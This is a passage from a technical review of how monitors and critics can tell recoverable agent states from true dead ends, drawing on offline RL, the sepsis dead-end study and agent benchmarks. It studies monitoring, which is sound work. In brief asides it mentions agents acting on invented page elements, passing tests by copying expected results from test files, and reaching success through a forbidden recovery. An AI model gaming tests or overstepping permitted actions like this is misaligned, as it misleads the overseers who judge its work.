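*PrefixGuard* also changes the monitor's target to whether a run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a file at step 10 and submits its failed work at step 40. A monitor that looks three steps ahead learns to treat states before about step 37 as safe, although the run was lost at step 10. Only the version with no limit on how far ahead it looks is trained to predict eventual failure.

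Huang and colleagues also checked runs against written rules, which bears more directly on dead ends. In one customer service task, the customer preferred exchanging some boots to returning them if the agent could not fulfil both requests. One agent started with a return, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. Another made the exchange first, then handled the return, and succeeded. The part of the monitor learned from outcomes put both runs in the same state, but a rule that tracked the order's status distinguished them. If no permitted action can cancel the return, no agent can make the preferred exchange after that point.

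A broken rule is not enough to show a dead end, because 21 of 265 successful runs also broke at least one of the five rules. Information about which actions the shop still allowed separated the two runs, and this information doesn't depend on which agent is acting.

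## What would it take to identify a true dead end?

Failed rollouts can't show that a state is a dead end, so identifying one requires knowing what the available actions can do. People can write that knowledge down, or a critic can learn it from records of many different actions.

### Successes give a lower bound

If policies π_1, π_2 and so on all continue from state s, then

V*(s) ≥ max_j V^π_j(s).

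Suppose three agents continue from a state eight times each. Two never succeed, and the third succeeds six times. The 95% lower limit on the third agent's success rate is 0.40, or about 0.32 after correcting for picking the best of three. V*(s) is therefore very probably above 0.32.

Trying more agents can raise this lower bound, but it never gives an upper bound below 1. Every available agent may fail from a state that is easy to save. Suppose that in state A, where a stored copy of the deleted file exists, agent X always restores the file but can't repair the program. Agent Y never restores the file, but repairs the program 90% of the time if the file is there. Both agents have a success rate of 0 from A, but a policy that lets X issue the first command and then switches to Y succeeds 90% of the time.

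### Labels that stay valid when the agent changes

Irpan and colleagues label an action feasible or catastrophic based only on what an optimal policy could do afterwards. Replacing the agent therefore changes the success rate but not the labels. However, the records can confirm only the feasible label.

They used these labels to compare critics for robots without running the robots. One of their two scores for a critic is

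(average rating of actions from successful runs) − (average rating of all recorded actions).

The score was tested on 15 models that grasp objects with a real robot arm, whose success rates ranged from 17% to 91%. Using 4,000 recorded attempts, it ranked the models almost in the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.50 for the best of three older measures.

This is good evidence that the score can pick a good robot policy, but the score would be a poor test for dead ends. If every recorded run from state A failed, A's actions count only in the second average. A critic that correctly rated A as recoverable would raise that average and get a worse score.

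They also proved a link between catastrophic actions and the success rate:

success rate ≥ 1 − T(ε + c).

Here T is the number of steps, and ε is the average chance per step that the agent makes its first catastrophic choice. The term c is the largest chance that the environment alone turns a feasible action into a dead end. With 100 steps, ε = 0.001 and c = 0, the success rate is at least 0.9. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0, which is uninformative. Fatemi and colleagues make the same objection for long tasks in risky environments.

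### Replacing the average with a maximum

A critic can estimate V* from records if its training target assumes the best next action instead of the agent's usual one. Let Q*(s, a) be the best possible success probability after action a. For a task that ends in success or failure,

Q*(s, a) = average of V*(s′) over the next states s′,

V*(s) = max_a Q*(s, a),

where V* is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. The first line averages over chance in the environment, and the second takes a maximum over the agent's choices. If the second line averaged over the choices of π, the same equations would give V^π.

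The maximum lets a critic combine pieces of different runs. In the earlier case, a state's only way out is five commands in a row, each with a 1% chance, so rollouts from that state succeed once in ten billion attempts. If some recorded runs also start from each of the four intermediate states, about 500 attempts are enough, on average, to record each of the five commands once in the state where it helps. The last command leads to success, so the state before it gets the value 1. The update passes this value back one step at a time until the first state has it too, even though no recorded run went from the first state to the goal.

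This works only if the commands have predictable effects and the critic can detect when one record begins where another ended. The second condition is hard to meet with language agents because two transcripts are rarely identical.

### Dead-end discovery, step by step

Fatemi and colleagues use this idea in a method called dead-end discovery, which they developed for patients in intensive care. It works as follows:

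1. Collect records that give a state, the action taken, the next state and, at the end of a run, the outcome.
2. Make two copies of the problem with the same states, actions and transition probabilities. In copy D, reaching a failure earns −1 and everything else earns 0. In copy R, reaching a success earns +1 and everything else earns 0.
3. Apply no discounting, so that a reward counts the same however late it comes.
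4. In each copy, repeatedly set Q(s, a) to the average of (reward + max_a′ Q(s′, a′)) over the recorded next states s′. After the end of a run, the value is 0.
5. Compare the learned values with two thresholds, one for each copy.

Under the best policy for copy D, the expected total reward is minus the probability of failure. So −Q*_D(s, a) is the lowest probability of failure that any future behaviour could achieve after taking action a in state s, and 1 + Q*_D(s, a) is the highest probability of avoiding failure.

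The value V*_D(s) is −1 exactly when s is a dead end. From a dead end, every run reaches a failure and collects −1, so the average is −1 whatever the agent does. Conversely, suppose every action in s has the value −1. Each action's value is an average of numbers between −1 and 0, so it can only be −1 if all of those numbers are −1. No next state can then be a success or have a value above −1. The same argument applies to each next state in turn, so every run from s ends in failure.

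Discounting would spoil this property. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a dead end that takes 50 steps to fail would have a value of −0.99^49 = −0.61, the same as a state with a 61% risk of immediate failure.

If every run has to end in success or failure, as it does for an agent with a turn limit, then V*_D = V* − 1 and V*_R = V*. The two copies then contain the same information, so comparing them can reveal learning errors. If a critic has learned −0.4 in copy D and 0.9 in copy R, then V* would be 0.6 according to the first and 0.9 according to the second, so at least one of them is wrong. Without a limit, the copies can disagree even if both are learned perfectly, because an agent that idles forever never fails and never succeeds, so both of its values are 0.

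In a problem with finitely many states and actions, suitable thresholds provably exist. The lowest value above −1 in copy D is then a fixed number, so some threshold separates actions certain to end badly from all others. A similar threshold in copy R separates actions that can guarantee success. A suspected dead end should fall below both. Fatemi and colleagues concede that the first threshold may have to be extremely close to −1, since a state with V* = 0.001 has the value −0.999 in copy D. A learned critic is unlikely to be that precise.

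### A toy problem and 19,611 patients

The method's first test was Life-Gate, a small grid in which the agent sees only its own position. Some exits mean life and others death. In one region, the agent drifts towards a death exit whatever it does. At each step it has a 70% chance of moving one square and otherwise stays put. Every square there is a dead end, but the agent fails only after a random delay.

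The learned value in copy D was −1 throughout this region and nowhere else, apart from some errors that arose because the researchers stopped training early. Thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 sorted most squares correctly. A critic trained on a clumsy player's rollouts would also have given low scores to many safe squares, since such a player often drifts into the region from nearby.

The second test used hospital records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. One network condensed each patient's history into a state every four hours, and the actions were 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drug doses. Two other networks learned the values for copies D and R. Fatemi and colleagues set the red-flag thresholds at −0.25 and 0.75 to balance missed cases against false alarms.

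In patients held out from training, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. About 32.6% of the patients who died stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of the survivors.

The held-out group had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, so these percentages correspond to about 92 deaths and 13 survivors. Roughly one patient in eight under a long red flag lived, so their states can't have been dead ends. Nobody can go back and test whether another treatment would have saved the patients who died. The flags clearly predict death, but a critic trained on average outcomes might predict it too, so the result doesn't confirm that any particular patient was beyond saving. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading a red flag as a mathematical dead end.

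The flags also differ from V* because V* is the value of a state's best action, while the researchers used the median over the 25 treatments. They chose the median because the highest estimate is often the least reliable. If one treatment would save a patient and the other 24 would not, the median marks the state as lost.

### What the records must contain

The maximum can find a way out only if the records contain it. Suppose none of the recorded agents restored the file in state A. The value of restoring it then depends on the number the critic started with. If untried actions start at 0 in copy D, they look completely safe, and both A and the true dead end B look recoverable. If they start at −1, they look hopeless, and both states look like dead ends. Neither starting value is evidence about whether a state can be saved. A neural network will instead estimate the value from similar actions,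 which may help, but that estimate is untested.

Taking the maximum also tends to favor overestimates. Suppose all 25 actions in a dead end have a true value of −1, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.2 too high on average, so the state appears to have a 20% chance of success. The estimate for the preceding state is trained on this inflated value and adds its own error. If nothing corrected these errors, a dead end four steps earlier would have an estimated value near 0 and look completely safe. Fatemi and colleagues therefore expect their method to miss some dead ends. They trained with a variant of the algorithm in which one network selects the best action and another estimates its value, which reduces the overestimation.

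Both difficulties are worse for language agents. The hospital had 25 treatments, but a command-line agent can type any text, so nearly every possible action is missing from the records.

A dead end leads only to other dead ends or to failure, so its value does not depend on the values of states that are not dead ends. Fatemi and colleagues point out that this makes learning which actions to avoid a much smaller problem than learning the best policy.

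### Settling for the best behaviour in the data

Implicit Q-learning, a method from 2021, avoids judging actions that nobody tried. It learns from recorded actions only, and fits V(s) to the better ones among them by minimising the average of

w × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²,

where the weight w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the ordinary average over recorded actions. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action.

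In state A, the original agent restores the file in one run out of 30. If the value after restoring it is held at 0.6 and the value of anything else at 0, the results are:

| τ | Value of state A | Value of state B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.46 | 0 |
| near 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

The gap between the two states grows from 0.02 to 0.60 without any new rollouts. A 2022 version for language models learns such values for individual tokens and uses them to shift the model's choice of next token.

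Both methods approximate the value of the best behaviour in the data, which may be well below V*. If no recorded run restored the file, A and B both get 0 for every τ. A high τ also makes the estimate depend on a few actions, so one wrong value can distort it.

### Which actions can the agent undo?

Some evidence about dead ends comes from the actions an agent takes. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether it can undo them. The paper studies users who change their request while the agent is working.

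| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | Another action makes up for it acceptably | Sending an email, then a correction |
| Irreversible | Nothing makes up for it, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting unique data without a backup |

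They show that if an irreversible action conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can satisfy the request in full. This follows from the definitions, so the difficult part is assigning the classes correctly. The same delete command is reversible in state A and irreversible in state B, so its label has to take the state into account.

An irreversible action does not always create a dead end. For example, deleting a file that nobody needs does no harm. Recovery at a prohibitive cost is still possible, so the fourth class includes some recoverable states. An agent can also reach a dead end without taking any irreversible action, if it has too few turns left to finish.

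The classes are more reliable for showing that a state is recoverable. If the agent has only read files and taken exactly reversible actions, some policy can undo those actions and start again, so V*(s) is at least the best success rate from the start with the turns left after undoing them. This applies to many of the runs that Shen and colleagues certified as past the "point of no return", since about half of those points came before the agent's first edit.

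Saved checkpoints give a similar bound. If the agent is permitted to return to a checkpoint, V*(s) is at least the best success rate from there with the remaining budget. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives an example where permission matters. An agent saves an approved version of a document and later a version that fails a required check. Both are on disk, but the rules forbid starting from the second. The agent could still restore the rejected version, repair it and produce a good final document, and the outcome alone wouldn't reveal that the recovery was forbidden. If V* counts only permitted behaviour, such a success doesn't prove that the state was recoverable.

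A checkpoint may also have been saved after the damage, and effects on outside systems can make it unsafe to resume from a checkpoint. Zhang and Liu give the example of a tool call that may have changed an outside system before it failed. Repeating the call could make the same change twice.

### Proving that the goal is out of reach

In a small environment with known rules, a program can list every state reachable from s through permitted actions. If none of them meets the goal, V*(s) is 0. In the customer service task described earlier, a return changed the order's status, and the shop doesn't allow exchanges after a return. A program could check this from the status and the shop's rules, without running an agent.

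Most environments are too large to list, but an easier version of the problem can take their place. Suppose we give the agent unlimited turns, administrator rights and every tool. These extra powers can only help, so

V*(s) ≤ V*(s in the easier problem).

If the goal is out of reach even then, s is a dead end in the original problem. In state B, for example, an administrator could search every disk and backup for the missing measurements. If the administrator finds a copy, the result is inconclusive, because the agent may not have access to it. Finding none supports the claim that B is a dead end, though the search might have missed a compressed copy or a way to recompute the numbers.

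State B also shows that a proof has to specify what information a policy can use. The maximum over all policies includes one that happens to type in the right measurements and passes the tests. To exclude it, we have to average each policy's success over all the files consistent with the agent's record. If the file held 1,000 numbers and each was equally likely to be any of 100 values, no policy could guess them all with a probability above 100^(−1000). The value 0 for state B therefore means a chance of success too small to matter.

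The agent may also be able to pass the tests without the measurements, by copying the expected results from the test files. In that case, whether B is a dead end depends on whether copying counts as success.

### Test sets with known answers

Benchmarks of impossible tasks offer states where V* is known or nearly known. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes "unachievable goal states", in which a user's request looks reasonable but the environment makes it impossible. For example, the user may ask the agent to fill in a field that doesn't exist on the page. The researchers ran agents on such tasks, froze each run at the point where the problem was visible, and asked other models for the next action.

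A judge model then decided whether each model had recognised the problem, kept searching without progress, or acted on something invented. The models with complete results acted on something invented 41% to 65% of the time on these tasks. GPT-4o did so 59% of the time, for instance by clicking a button that wasn't there. The models are now old, and the judge agreed with human annotators on only about 76% of a sample of cases. Even so, these models often missed an impossibility that was plain from the text they were given.

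*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with 263 pairs of tasks, each made up of one that the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one that it should decline. The two differ by one controlled change to the instruction, the environment or the tools. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

Three of the eight kinds of change in the pairs could make a task impossible: missing tools, failing tools and contradictory constraints. The others include ambiguous requests and risky actions, where the agent could proceed but shouldn't.

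The evidence for the two sides of a pair also differs in strength. For the task the agent should carry out, a program executes a full solution in the environment, which proves that the task is solvable. For the task the agent should decline, a second model searches for counterexamples, but finding none doesn't prove that the task is impossible. Three people independently rated 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed.

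The models recognised missing tools much better than contradictions, on average handling both versions correctly in 67% of pairs with missing tools and 33% of pairs with contradictory constraints. Three of them, including Claude Opus 4.7, always declined the impossible version of a missing-tools pair when they could do the solvable one. Language models can therefore detect some kinds of impossibility by reading the situation, without any rollouts, but they don't always act on what they read. When the problem appeared only during a run, 74% of the failures to decline came after the agent had already seen the problem in a tool's output.

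A critic's developer can't use these benchmarks' success scores directly to test for dead ends. An agent passes an impossible task by declining it, so V* is near 1 for both versions. The developer would have to score whether the agent can deliver what the user originally asked for.

### A direct test with matched pairs

The pairs from Liu and colleagues have another weakness as a test of critics. The models completed 80.6% of the solvable versions on average, so the agent's own success rate already separates most solvable tasks from impossible ones. A critic that estimates only V^π could do very well on these pairs.

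The direct test needs pairs in which the agent fails equally often from both states although only one is a dead end:

1. Find states from which the agent fails in hundreds of rollouts.
2. Keep those from which another agent or a written solution succeeds, which proves that they are recoverable.
3. For each one, build a twin that differs in a single fact that closes every way out, and prove this from the rules of the environment. State A becomes state B if the stored copy never existed.
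4. Make sure that the transcript reveals the fact, since no critic could otherwise tell the twins apart.
5. Run the agent from both twins and drop any pair in which its success rates differ measurably.
6. Ask the critic to score both states, and count how often the recoverable one gets the higher score. A tie counts as half.

Tool failures are a convenient way to build such pairs. Suppose a function stops working mid-task and a different combination of functions can still reach the goal. The state is recoverable, but agents often fail to find that combination, so their success rate is low. Disabling that combination as well turns the state into a dead end.

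Ideal critics with different targets would get different results:

| What the critic estimates | Recoverable state | Dead end | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's success rate | 0 | 0 | 50% (all ties) |
| Whether the last step was a mistake | mistake | mistake | 50% (all ties) |
| V* | near 1 | 0 | 100% |

Step 5 matters because if the agent succeeds even 2% of the time from the recoverable state, a perfect critic of that agent would rank every pair correctly without estimating V*. One way to get a success rate of exactly 0 is to use an agent whose software lacks a tool that the task's rules allow.

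The test also needs enough pairs. With 100 pairs, a critic that guesses at random will rank between 40 and 60 of them correctly about 95% of the time. A developer needs about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a critic that ranks 60% of pairs correctly from one that guesses.

A harder version of the test would vary how the transcripts look. In some pairs, the recoverable state could follow a long series of errors, while the dead end could follow an orderly run in which one command destroyed the only copy of needed data. A critic that judges states by whether the agent seems confused would prefer the dead end and score below 50% on these pairs. Other pairs should reverse the pattern so that no simple rule about appearance works across the whole test.

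MIRAGE-Bench and AgentAbstain don't provide this test, because they evaluate how agents behave rather than how critics score states, and they don't match their cases on the agent's success rate. The test's pairs could also be used to compare different critics, such as one trained on this agent's outcomes, one trained on the successes of many stronger agents, and a language model that reads the transcript and answers whether any permitted action could still finish the task.
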